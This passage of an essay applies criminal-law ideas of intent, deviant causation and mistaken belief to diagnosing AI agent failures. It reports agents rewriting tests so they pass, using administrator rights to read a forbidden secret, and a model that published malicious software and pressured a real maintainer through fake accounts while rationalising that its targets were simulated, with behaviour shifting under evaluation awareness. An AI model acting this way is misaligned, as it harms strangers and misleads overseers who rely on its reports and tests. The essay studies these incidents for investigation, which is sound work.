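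The rule that identity does not matter also has a legal limit that makes it of little help with agents. It applies only when the intended and actual targets are equivalent, and for agents they usually aren't. The developer wanted to delete the test database and had every right to do so. Similarly, a security tester commits no crime by breaking into the systems of a company that hired them to do it. If the tester confuses two names and breaks into a stranger's system instead, there is no criminal intention towards the company to carry over to the stranger. A court would have to ask what the tester believed and whether the belief was reasonable, and engineers would want to know much the same things.

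## Results reached by an unplanned route

A person can bring about exactly the result they wanted, on the right target, in a way they never planned. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. AI agents can produce these chains too, and an investigator who compares only the intended and actual outcomes will miss them, because the two match.

### The climber and the assassin

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally, because he never chose to let go.

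Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* describes an assassin who shoots at a victim and misses. The noise wakes a rival, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same person, and the rival shoots the victim dead. If the assassin hadn't fired, the rival would have stayed asleep and the victim would have lived. So the missed shot helped cause the death the assassin wanted, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed anybody.

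Philosophers call the climber's case *basic* deviance, because the causal chain deviates before he acts, between his wish and the movement of his hand, and the assassin's case *nonbasic* deviance, because the chain deviates after he has acted. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that someone in the assassin's position has at least intentionally fired a gun at a person, whereas the climber has performed no action at all.

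Both kinds could occur in an agent. Suppose an agent writes out a command to delete a database while reasoning about whether to run it, and faulty software around the model executes anything that looks like a command. Like the climber, the agent has caused the deletion merely by thinking about it. Or suppose the agent does run the command, but it fails and the error triggers an automatic cleanup job that deletes the same database, which is closer to the missed shot. In both cases the trace contains an apparent plan to delete the database, and the database is gone, so an investigator could easily conclude that the plan worked.

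Not every departure from a plan is deviant. Keil says that hardly anything happens exactly as people intend, because plans leave most details open. A causal chain is also not deviant if the person notices the interference and adjusts the plan. AI agents revise their plans after almost every tool output, so the plan an agent had when it took the decisive action may differ greatly from the one it started with. An investigator should therefore compare the result with the plan the agent had at the time of that action.

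### Victims who were not yet dead

Courts have faced a version of this problem in which an attacker wrongly believes the victim is dead and then kills them by disposing of the body. In the Privy Council's *Meli v The Queen* (1954), an appeal to London from what is now Lesotho, four men had planned to kill another man. They took him to a hut and hit him over the head. Believing him dead, they rolled him over a low cliff and made the scene look like an accident. Medical evidence showed that the blows were not severe enough to kill him. He died of exposure at the foot of the cliff.

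The defence argued that the men had intended to kill the victim when they hit him, but that he died from being left below the cliff, not from the blows, and by then they thought he was already dead. No single act had both been intended to kill him and caused his death, the defence said, so the men were guilty of culpable homicide at most. The judges upheld the murder convictions. They refused to divide up "what was really one transaction", because the men had done all of it to carry out a single plan.

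*„dolus generalis“*, an outline for law students from Freie Universität Berlin, describes the best-known German case, from 1960. During a quarrel, a woman stuffed two handfuls of sand into another woman's mouth to suffocate her. The victim fell unconscious, and the attacker, taking her for dead, threw her into a cesspit, where she drowned. An older German court had dealt with such cases through *general intent* (*dolus generalis*), the idea that the intention to kill continues through the disposal of the body. Critics call this a fiction, because someone who thinks she is disposing of a corpse does not intend to kill anyone.

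The alternative is to focus on the sand. The attacker did intend to kill when she used it, and it helped cause the death, because without it she would not have thought the woman dead and thrown her into the pit. Lawyers disagree about whether drowning departs too far from the suffocation she had planned. Those who consider it within ordinary experience find a completed killing, while those who consider it too untypical find an attempted killing followed by a negligent one. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld a conviction for the completed crime. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, has taken the same view since a 1938 case in which a killer threw a victim he believed dead into a stream.

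A recent decision, BGH (2025), shows how far a killing can depart from the killer's plan and still count as murder in the German court. A man stopped his car beside a motorway and stabbed his former wife, intending to kill her. She escaped through the opposite door and ran in panic onto the road, where a lorry killed her. The trial court did not convict him of completed murder because he had not thought such a flight possible. The Bundesgerichtshof changed the verdict to murder because her flight met much the same test of foreseeability as the mix-up in the farm-heir case. Even if he did not foresee it, anyone could have predicted that a woman under attack in a car beside a motorway might run into the traffic.

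Investigators should also distinguish what an agent predicted from what it could have predicted. They can look for evidence of what it predicted in its trace and in reruns, but what it could have predicted depends on the information it had.

### Too remote or accidental

The Model Penal Code contains a similar test. If a crime requires an intended result, an unplanned version of that result still counts if the harm is of the same kind and did not occur in a way "too remote or accidental" to fairly hold the person liable. Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, gives the classic example of a gunman who shoots and misses. The intended victim runs away and, twenty blocks later, is killed by a falling piano that was being hoisted to a high window. Everyone agrees that the gunman is guilty only of attempted murder.

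Robinson accepts the test but thinks the Code's drafters were wrong to make it part of what the defendant must have had in mind. Suppose a gunman aims at the heart and hits a lung, so that the victim drowns in his own blood. No one cares about the difference, but under the Code's wording, jurors would have to consider whether drowning in blood and heart failure are the same kind of harm. Robinson would treat remoteness as a question about how strongly the act and the result are connected, and believes that the confusion helped lead most states to reject the provision. Separating intent from causation is useful for agent failures too, because the two questions need different evidence. Reruns of the model can help establish what it was aiming at, but the link between a command and a lost database has to be traced through the logs of the systems in between.

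Robinson's change doesn't settle the case of the two assassins. Bernstein points out that the victim's death was foreseeable, since the assassin was shooting at him, but the way it came about was not. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Intentional or knowing causation; different result from that intended or contemplated* (1972) adds a factor that fits the case better, which is whether the result is "too dependent on another's volitional conduct". The rival assassin himself decided to shoot, which is surely why people hesitate to blame the one who missed. An investigator can apply the same idea to a system of several AI agents without deciding whether machines have a will. If one agent's failed command prompts another agent to act, the second agent's decision needs its own diagnosis.

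Bernstein doubts that any general rule will work. A bullet that bounces off a slab of marble and kills the intended victim also takes an unplanned route, yet most people would call the killing murder. Bernstein also thinks it would be very hard to measure how far a chain of events has departed from a plan.

### Would a different plan have changed the result?

The philosophers Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop proposed a criterion that doesn't require measuring distance. In Bishop's version, which Keil quotes, if the agent's intention had been different, "the resulting behavior would have differed correspondingly". Applied to results, a result counts as intended only if it would have varied with the plan.

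The climber fails this test, which is the right result. Had he planned to let go ten minutes later, or to lower the man a little first, the same attack of nerves would have loosened his grip at the same moment. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, reaches a similar diagnosis by asking how much detail a cause needs. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle, the cause is that the triangle is red, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Likewise, the thought of harming someone unnerved the climber, and the details about ropes and grip made no difference. Any other source of the same nervousness would have had the same effect.

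The assassin is a trickier case because his behaviour did follow his plan. If he had wanted to kill somebody else, he would have aimed elsewhere. But the noise would still have woken the rival, who would still have shot the same victim, so the death did not depend on whom the assassin planned to kill.

The criterion is less decisive for the two court cases. If the four men in *Meli* had planned only to beat their victim and leave him in the hut, he would probably have lived. His death depended on a plan that included both killing him and staging an accident, which supports the Privy Council's view. But if the attacker in the hallway had wanted only to silence the other woman, the sand might still have made her victim lose consciousness, and the attacker might still have panicked and thrown her into the cesspit. In *Church*, an English case of 1965, a man did throw a woman into a river after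 a fight because he thought she was dead. She drowned, and the jury acquitted him of murder. So the cesspit death may not have depended on the intention to kill, and the criterion could separate two cases that the courts treated alike.

The verdict also depends on which alternative plan the investigator chooses. If the attacker in the hallway had targeted a different woman, a different woman would have drowned, and the result would seem to have followed the plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention has the same weakness, since somebody has to choose the alternatives. I think the best choice is usually a small change to the detail in dispute. If the dispute is whether the attacker killed intentionally, the investigator should change the intention to kill and keep the same victim.

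Keil's more basic objection is that people cannot know beforehand what would have happened under plans they didn't adopt, so the criterion can't be part of a theory that explains intentional action by the beliefs and desires that caused it. This is a serious problem for a definition but a much smaller one for an investigator, who works afterwards and only needs a test. Investigators can only guess how a human defendant's alternative plans would have turned out, but they can run the alternatives with an AI agent.

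### Editing the plan

The reruns in Anthropic's investigation mostly changed the evidence the model saw. To apply this criterion, the investigator would change the plan instead. They would restart the agent after it has decided to delete a database but before it has issued the command, and replace the database's name in its reasoning and instructions with another. They would then let the agent continue in a copy of the environment and record the command and the result. They would repeat this many times, with and without the edit.

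If the command and the result both change to match the edited plan, the original deletion probably happened the way the agent intended. If the command names the new database but the old one still disappears, the deviation happened after the agent acted, as in the cleanup job example. If the old command appears regardless of the plan, the software around the model may be running commands that the model never chose to issue, which should be visible in the software's own logs. Alternatively, the written plan may never have controlled the agent's behaviour. This is a real possibility because Claude Mythos 5 often changed what it wrote about whether its target was real without changing what it did.

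The copy of the environment has to include the outside process that produced the result, such as the cleanup job. Without that job, the original deletion won't recur and the investigator will learn nothing about why it happened. Having a language model imitate the tools' outputs, as Anthropic did, is even less suitable here. It can show whether the agent's commands follow its plan, but the model invents what happens after each command.

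### Wanted results, unwanted routes

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent instead rewrites the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does. If the recorded intended outcome is "all tests pass", there is no gap between the intended and actual outcomes. Someone classifying runs by outcome alone would count this one as a success and never examine it.

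METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions in METR's capability evaluations that the evaluators judged to be cheating. They think there were probably other attempts that failed. Their public collection of 44 incidents, which also draws on company reports, includes only the 18 from these evaluations that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The evaluations show that a passing score can hide a failure, and that this has happened many times. But the count is a poor measure of how common cheating is, since it is not a share of all the solutions METR examined.

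Anyone who looked beyond the score could usually find the evidence. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. Some would have taken more effort to catch, because in five of them the agent had taken steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

The agent in the example planned to rewrite the tests, did so, and got the result it expected, so from its point of view the chain was not deviant. The route was unplanned only for the developer, who assumed that the tests would pass because the program worked. As with Rosahl and Rose, the description depends on whose plan one uses, and the report should include both. Criminal law is of limited help because its cases start from a harmful result, and the court decides whether to blame the defendant for it. In a cheating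 run, the principal may get exactly the result it requested and object only to the route.

The criterion of variation still works if the investigator applies it to the developer's plan. The developer wanted the test results to depend on the quality of the program, so the investigator can break the program on purpose and run the tests again. If they still pass, the original pass was no evidence that the program worked. This would not catch every form of cheating. For example, the investigator would need a test with new inputs to catch an agent that had stored the expected answers in the program.

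*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a Cornell University study of how agents respond to ordinary errors, describes a more complicated example. An agent lacked permission to read a local file containing a secret value. It searched the computer, opened a log of administrator commands, and discovered that it had administrator rights. It then used those rights to print the system's entire environment settings, which included the secret, and returned the value without opening the file. The answer was right, but the printout also exposed the researchers' access key for OpenAI's models. An automatic check of the answer would have missed this leak, though a check of everything the agent had disclosed would have found it.

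### From a missing page to campus security

An agent can also cause harm by a route that nobody planned. While setting up their study, Jha and colleagues asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, and the agent received a simulated "404" error, the usual response for a missing page. The table shows what happened next.

| Link | Was it foreseeable to the agent? |
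|---|---|
| The file is missing | Yes, since missing pages are common |
| The agent writes a script to guess other addresses on the site and collect information about its structure | The agent's own choice |
| It tries search engines and an internet archive, and the search engines temporarily block it | The search was its choice, and the block was a foreseeable response to automated queries |
| It finds the researcher's public code repositories, copies every text file and reads them all | The agent's own choice |
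| One file contains an AI safety test with requests for instructions on making a bioweapon | Not this particular file, but the agent could expect irrelevant or unsuitable material |
| The OpenAI account behind the agent is flagged, blocked and reported to the billing contact | Perhaps, if the agent considered that its provider screens the text it processes |
| University administrators and campus security become involved | No |

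The missing page was a necessary cause, since the agent would presumably not have searched if the page had been there. In the study, agents with the same tasks and no injected errors hardly ever did anything harmful. But a missing page does not normally lead to campus security. The agent also chose to widen its search several times, and to find another place to look when the search engines blocked it. A competent agent could have stopped at any of these decisions and told the user that the page was missing.

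The agent found the file of dangerous test questions partly through bad luck. The study targeted the websites of machine-learning researchers, where such a file was less surprising than it would have been elsewhere, but the agent could hardly have predicted it. Campus security's involvement, the last link in the chain, also depended on decisions by people at the university. Under Hawaii's wording, that would be a good reason not to attribute the involvement to the agent's search.

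Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Bernstein shows that American courts have disagreed about this in negligence cases. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a railway collision left the plaintiff unhurt at first but restarted an engine whose driver had jumped off, and the engine then hit and injured the plaintiff. He won, although nobody could have foreseen that sequence. In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, a woman running from a refinery fire tripped over a chair in her own bakery and had a miscarriage. She lost because the judges thought the company could not have foreseen a chair that she hadn't seen. Under the stricter approach in *Mauney*, the agent could not have foreseen the trouble at the university, but under the approach in *Bunting*, it was enough that copying a stranger's files in bulk could cause trouble for somebody.

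The generous description is more useful for preventing a repeat. A filter for text about bioweapons might have stopped this accident, but not a later one in which the agent collected private letters. Jha and colleagues removed the website from their study, and later released their code with outside connections off by default and their own websites as targets. These settings stop the sequence of events early and protect against many other routes, but they don't make the agent less ready to keep searching.

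### Does the route identify the class?

An unplanned route alone does not show which of the three classes a failure belongs to. If faulty software runs a deletion command that the agent was only considering, and the agent had no sign of the fault, the deletion is an environment surprise. If the agent had read that failed commands trigger a cleanup job and ran a risky command anyway, a similar deletion looks more like a capability error. An agent that rewrites tests may have learned to pursue passing scores instead of working programs, but it may also have misread the request, and one successful run is not enough to tell which.

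The missing-page incident fits more than one category. The agent was trying to get the file its user wanted, so nothing in the incident itself suggests a wrong goal. The indiscriminate copying was poor judgement and therefore a capability error, while the contents of the one disastrous file were closer to an environment surprise. If the same agent took similar measures across many unrelated tasks, including after clear instructions to stop, that would strengthen the case that it had learned a goal of finishing regardless of the consequences.

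When an agent reaches a result by an unplanned route, the investigator has a reason to distrust that result as evidence of the agent's aim. It is better to judge the aim from the last step the agent clearly chose. In the case of the blocked account, that step was copying every file, and the block doesn't suggest that the agent was looking for weapons instructions. The other agent's last clear choice was to rewrite the tests, and the fact that they then passed doesn't suggest that it was trying to write a working program.

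## Mistaken beliefs: honest, careless or convenient

The last step an agent clearly chose is good evidence of its aim only if the investigator knows what the agent believed about its situation. An agent that publishes malicious software may be attacking strangers, or it may believe it is in an exercise with no real targets, and it would run the same command in either case. Criminal courts often have to decide how to treat defendants who were mistaken about the facts or the law, and their rules are a useful starting point.

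### Mistakes of fact

A hunter who shoots a walker, having taken him for a deer, has made a mistake of fact. The textbook section *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains that each element of an offence requires purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence, and that a mistake is a defence if it rules out the required state of mind. Section 2.04 of the Code applies this rule to mistakes of fact rather than treating them as a special excuse. The hunter did not knowingly shoot a person, but if he fired into a rustling bush without looking properly, a court could still convict him of a crime that requires only recklessness or negligence. Similarly, under section 16 of the German Criminal Code, someone unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence does not act intentionally but may be liable for negligence.

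In the English case *Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that a mistaken belief does not have to be reasonable to support a defence. A man saw a youth rob a woman, caught him and forced him to the ground. Williams, who had not seen the robbery, thought the man was assaulting the youth. The man falsely claimed to be a police officer and could not produce a warrant card, so Williams punched him. The court quashed Williams's conviction for assault. Jurors had to judge him on the facts as he believed them, and if he really held the belief, its unreasonableness was "neither here nor there". However, a jury is less likely to accept that a defendant held an unreasonable belief.

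The Model Penal Code takes a middle course. Under section 3.09, someone who honestly but carelessly believes he needs to use force cannot use that belief as a defense if the charge requires only carelessness.

If an agent honestly mistook the live database for the test one, it did not intend to act on the customers' records, even if the mistake was foolish. Whether the mistake was reasonable is a separate question, which helps an investigator decide whether the failure was an environment surprise or a capability error.

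Some mistakes reduce the blame without removing it. Under *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024), which follow the Code here, a defendant who would have been guilty of another offence if the facts were as he believed is liable at the level of that offence. For example, someone who burgles a house believing it is a shop is still guilty of burglary. The case of the agent that wiped PocketOS's live database is similar, because nobody had asked it to delete anything in the staging environment either. A report that recorded only its wrong guess would leave out the unrequested deletion.

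### Mistakes about rules and permission

Not knowing that something is a crime is usually no defence. According to Understanding Criminal Law's *§ 13.03 Model Penal Code* (2018), the prosecution need not show that the defendant knew the law, or was careless about it, unless the crime's definition requires this. *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law* (England, 2024) examines how this rule conflicts with the principle that a crime requires a guilty mind. The conflict has become more common as the criminal law has grown more complex.

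Suppose a man takes someone else's bicycle because he misread a contract and thinks the bicycle is his. His mistake is about law, but he is not a thief, because he did not intend to take anyone else's property. New Jersey Courts' *Ignorance or Mistake* quotes a decision that distinguishes mistakes about "some external body of law", such as contract law here, from ignorance of the criminal statute itself. German law is more forgiving of people who don't realise they are doing wrong. Under section 17, they are not guilty if the mistake was unavoidable, and the court may reduce the sentence if it was avoidable.

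A mistaken belief in permission can be about facts or about rules. Claude Opus 4.7, which thought it was authorised to attack a real company, may have believed that the company had agreed to take part, or that an exercise permits attacks on anything within reach. German courts would generally treat the first mistake like a mistake of fact and the second as a mistake of law under section 17.

People who relied on official advice have a better excuse. *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision*, by Chin, Fontaine and colleagues, explains that even they had no defence at common law, so a person could follow a prosecutor's wrong advice and still be guilty. The Model Penal Code allows a defence if the reliance was reasonable. The commentary in *HRS 0702 0220*, Hawaii's version of the rule, argues that discouraging people from relying on official statements would serve no social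 purpose while those statements remain in effect.

Operators of AI agents have a similar interest in being believed. In the exercise that led Claude Mythos 5 to publish malicious software, the instructions said that there was no internet access. This was a false statement of fact, not of law, but it came from the party the model had most reason to trust about its environment. It was therefore reasonable for the model to suspect a simulation when it first reached the internet, though it is harder to say how long that suspicion remained reasonable.

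### Attempts that could not succeed

A mistake can also make a person guiltier than the outcome suggests. In *Shivpuri* (1986), a man was caught with a suitcase that he believed contained heroin or cannabis. It contained snuff or some other harmless vegetable matter. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drugs offence, overruling its own decision from a year earlier. He had done everything he meant to do, and his actions fell short of the full offence only because he was wrong about the contents.

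The same reasoning applies to safety tests in simulated environments. A model that attacks a simulated victim it believes is a real person is in Shivpuri's position, and the lack of actual harm is not reassuring. But if the model recognises that the victim is fake, it has not tried to hurt anyone. The investigator therefore has to establish whether the model believed the victim was real, which can't be determined by counting attacks.

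### Wilful blindness

Some people avoid finding out what they would rather not know. In the American case *Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car across the border from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment and denied knowing it was there. The appeals court upheld his conviction because deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge.

Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The rule therefore covers a driver who strongly suspects that a compartment in his car contains drugs and chooses not to look, but not a driver who has convinced himself that the compartment is empty, however convenient he finds that belief.

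Prosecutors might still charge that driver with a crime of *recklessness*, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even one that is not highly probable. But these rules have no separate category for a belief that someone holds because it suits them. Courts ask whether the belief was real and, for some offences, whether it was reasonable. For an AI agent, it may be most important to find out why the belief persisted, because the reason determines what needs to change.

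### "Smells like the REAL internet"

About 30 actions into its run, Mythos 5 found credentials in the exercise that let it reach the real internet. By action 69 it had decided to publish its malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software.

At action 81 the model noticed that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next action it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic gave two of the model's reasons in July. The model did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' identities), although they were genuine, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof of staging, although the date was correct.

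The model then took more than a thousand actions trying to upload the package. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to obtain money to buy a number, and looked for cryptocurrency, before it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the model was preparing another when the session ended.

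Some of its behaviour makes more sense if it really thought it was in a simulation. At a real payment page, it entered a card number that programmers use for testing. It also wondered whether a cryptocurrency processor might have a "simulate payment" button. If it had been sure these services were real, it would have had little reason to expect either to work, although it had nothing to lose by trying them.

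### Three readings of the same belief

Anthropic's July report treated the episode as a *sincere mistake*, in which the model had false but understandable grounds for thinking the internet was simulated and acted accordingly. It could also have been a *careless mistake*, which the model would have corrected if it had paid proper attention, or a *motivated belief*, which the model reached or kept partly because it allowed the task to continue. Calling the belief motivated means that it depended on what it would permit as well as on the evidence, and need not imply that the model has feelings.

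| Situation | Sincere mistake | Careless mistake | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that the target is real | Model becomes more cautious | Model becomes more cautious once it notices | Model may acknowledge the evidence but carries on |
| Long run with mounting evidence | Belief follows the evidence | Belief changes little | Belief hardens as more depends on it |
| Errors in reading evidence | Towards whatever the instructions suggest | In no particular direction | Towards whatever lets the task continue |
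| Question presented as private | Same answer | Same answer | Possibly a franker answer |

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the run's tool outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be real, compared with about 1% in the original reasoning. The false statement about internet access may excuse part of that gap, but it is hard to see how it could justify dismissing almost every output over more than 1,800 actions.

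Carelessness probably contributed to Mythos 5's mistaken belief, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment negligent as well as biased. But the research model in another of the incidents did run such tests, and wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on the question. It still concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns.

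### Evidence that changed the words only

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. Adding evidence that the surroundings were real raised the share of reruns in which the model remarked that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Anthropic also restarted the model from action 58, when it was only exploring. Between 74% and 89% of those reruns included such actions, whether the edits made the surroundings look real or fake, and the difference was again not significant. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

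This is the best evidence in the first incident against both the sincere and the careless readings, but it isn't conclusive. "Might be real" is weaker than "is real", and a model that thought the risk was small could carry on without contradicting itself. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for probabilities, it typically gave low ones, such as 5% or 10%.

Given those numbers, wilful blindness is the wrong legal comparison, because it requires a high probability and 5% is not high. Recklessness fits better, at least if the numbers are meaningful, because a 5% chance is a substantial risk when the possible result is an attack on strangers and the only benefit is solving an exercise.

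In every rerun, Mythos 5 gave up its original upload route once a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. This is evidence against the worst interpretation, that the model did not care whether its victims were real. A sincerely mistaken agent would have stopped at this point. An agent that had believed what was convenient could also have stopped, since the statement left no room for a convenient interpretation, but that explanation is hard to refute because it fits both carrying on and stopping. We can say at most that Mythos 5 waited until there was no doubt that the target was real, whereas a cautious agent would have stopped when it was probably real.

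### Private answers and hidden doubts

An honest answer should not depend on who will read it. Mythos 5's admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic called the question private, which modestly supports the view that its mistaken beliefs are motivated. But even in private the model usually denied any risk, and a promise of privacy may invite speculation as well as candour. In a related test, the model admitted possible harm 13% of the time straight after dangerous actions and 17% of the time after others, a difference too small to mean much.

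The readings of internal activations are weak evidence for the same conclusion. They suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. If so, it was less sure than it claimed, which counts against a sincere and settled belief. But the model could have had doubts without knowing the truth, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### A second incident

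In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people again during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfigured connection did not cause the model's false belief this time.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It referred to its targets as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model from a summary of its earlier work, the kind that long-running agents use in place of the full record. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the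 maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns, including those where it only prepared for an attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 reruns.

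These results are hard to reconcile with the PyPI case, where a single line stopped the upload. Timing may explain some of the difference. That line appeared in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan, while the institute's clarifications were in a long summary of an attack already under way. Instructions also have less effect as the model keeps working, as Anthropic found with its reminders about scope.

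Järviniemi and colleagues then asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it more often answered that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether new evidence could explain this, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge what the tool outputs showed. It judged that they were evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, had no bearing on it in six, and supported it in only one. The attacking model's stated belief was therefore moving away from the evidence, which we would not expect if the mistake were sincere or careless. This is probably the strongest result in favour of motivated belief.

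The model's arguments were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though human programmers keep such files too. In about a third, it argued that a fair exercise must have a reliable solution, so this route must be allowed. That argument assumes the route was part of the exercise. In 2%, it cited things it had posted itself.

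All the invalid justifications supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is only limited evidence of bias, because the maintainer was real and a model can hardly support a false conclusion with good arguments. The comparison between models is more useful. Less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid justifications, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation.

Habit is a serious alternative to motivated belief as an explanation, though. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and justified this by reasoning, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Such a habit would produce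 one-sided errors even without pressure from the task, but it explains less well why the belief grew stronger during the attack.

A good way to tell a habit from a convenient belief would be to give the agent a task it can finish only if its surroundings are real, then show it evidence that they are fake. An agent acting out of habit would still call them simulated, but one that believes whatever serves the task would wrongly call them real.

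One experiment suggests that pressure to finish matters. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When Anthropic restarted the model near the point where its original target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time and so never went on to attack strangers. When it got this option only after its long deliberation about the internet, the model gave up within ten turns in just 40% of reruns. This was a different model, but the result fits the idea that an agent with no acceptable way to stop tends to find reasons to continue.

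### The 150-run replication

To find out whether the PyPI incident was a fluke, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted how often models did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

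Mythos 5 treated the entire environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed the people it met were bots or actors. It never stated that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused harm only after saying that the environment was simulated, and they said this less often than Mythos 5 did.

The percentages are difficult to interpret because the models were correct that the environment was simulated. In the situation they described, there was nobody to hurt, so they were not in Shivpuri's position. But Mythos 5 had given much the same description on the real internet, where it was false. The replication cannot show whether a model recognised the simulation or reached a convenient conclusion that happened to be right. Anthropic suspects biased reasoning here too, but did not repeat its follow-up tests on these runs. The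 automated auditor that simulated the environment was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised all the rates.

The institute's own tests come closer to *Shivpuri*. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. In these tests, Mythos 5 called the online services real more often than simulated. In 40% of the runs where it attacked, it reasoned explicitly about real-world harm. Some of these runs look like attempts to do something the model thought might hurt people, although it often contradicted itself within a single run.

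The newer models' rates may be much lower partly because these models more often suspect that their conduct is being tested. A model that suspects this is more likely to behave well, whereas one that thinks its victims are fake is more likely to attack them. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

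The problem continues in later models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and had let this influence a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this changed the model's behaviour.

### Where a convenient belief belongs

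A false belief that persists because it is useful does not fit neatly into any of the three classes of agent failure. Environment surprise describes the start of the PyPI incident well, because the setup was faulty, the instructions were false, and a competent agent might have been wrong for a while. By action 82, however, the model had noticed a sign that the internet was real and had stated what that would mean.

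Capability error, the obvious alternative, seems a poor fit even though Mythos 5 reasoned badly. A capability error prevents an agent from reaching the right goal, so correcting the error should correct the behaviour. Most corrections changed what Mythos 5 said but left its actions much the same. Better reasoning skills might not help either, and could even produce more persuasive excuses.

The remaining explanation is goal misgeneralization. In training environments where every victim was simulated, "finish the task" and "finish the task unless it would hurt somebody" could easily earn the same reward, much as going right and getting the coin did in CoinRun. When the strangers were real, the two goals called for different actions, and Mythos 5 kept working on the task. This explanation has gaps. The model did abandon its original route when told plainly that the host was real, so it had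 not learned to finish no matter what. Anthropic also found no definite root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training, though one might expect it to if training had directly rewarded it.

The effects of retraining give this classification some support. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with a wider range of alignment exercises. Such exercises include impossible tasks in which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. On a 1 to 10 scale of biased reasoning, with 10 the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the version both started from. Impossible tasks teach a model when to stop, but do little to help it recognise a genuine certificate. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, so it is suggestive at best.

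An investigator could provisionally record a case like this as a wrong goal and list the false belief separately as part of how the agent pursued that goal. If reruns showed that correcting the belief reliably stopped the behaviour, the investigator should change the verdict to capability error or environment surprise.

If the mistaken belief were the main problem, the solution would be to help agents tell real systems from simulated ones. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, instead advises the model to "behave as if the consequences may be real". An agent that followed this advice would have given up the upload at action 82, whether or not it believed that PyPI was simulated. It might also refuse to attack targets that really are simulated, which would make hacking exercises a poor measure of what it can do.

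## Telling environment surprise from the agent's own error

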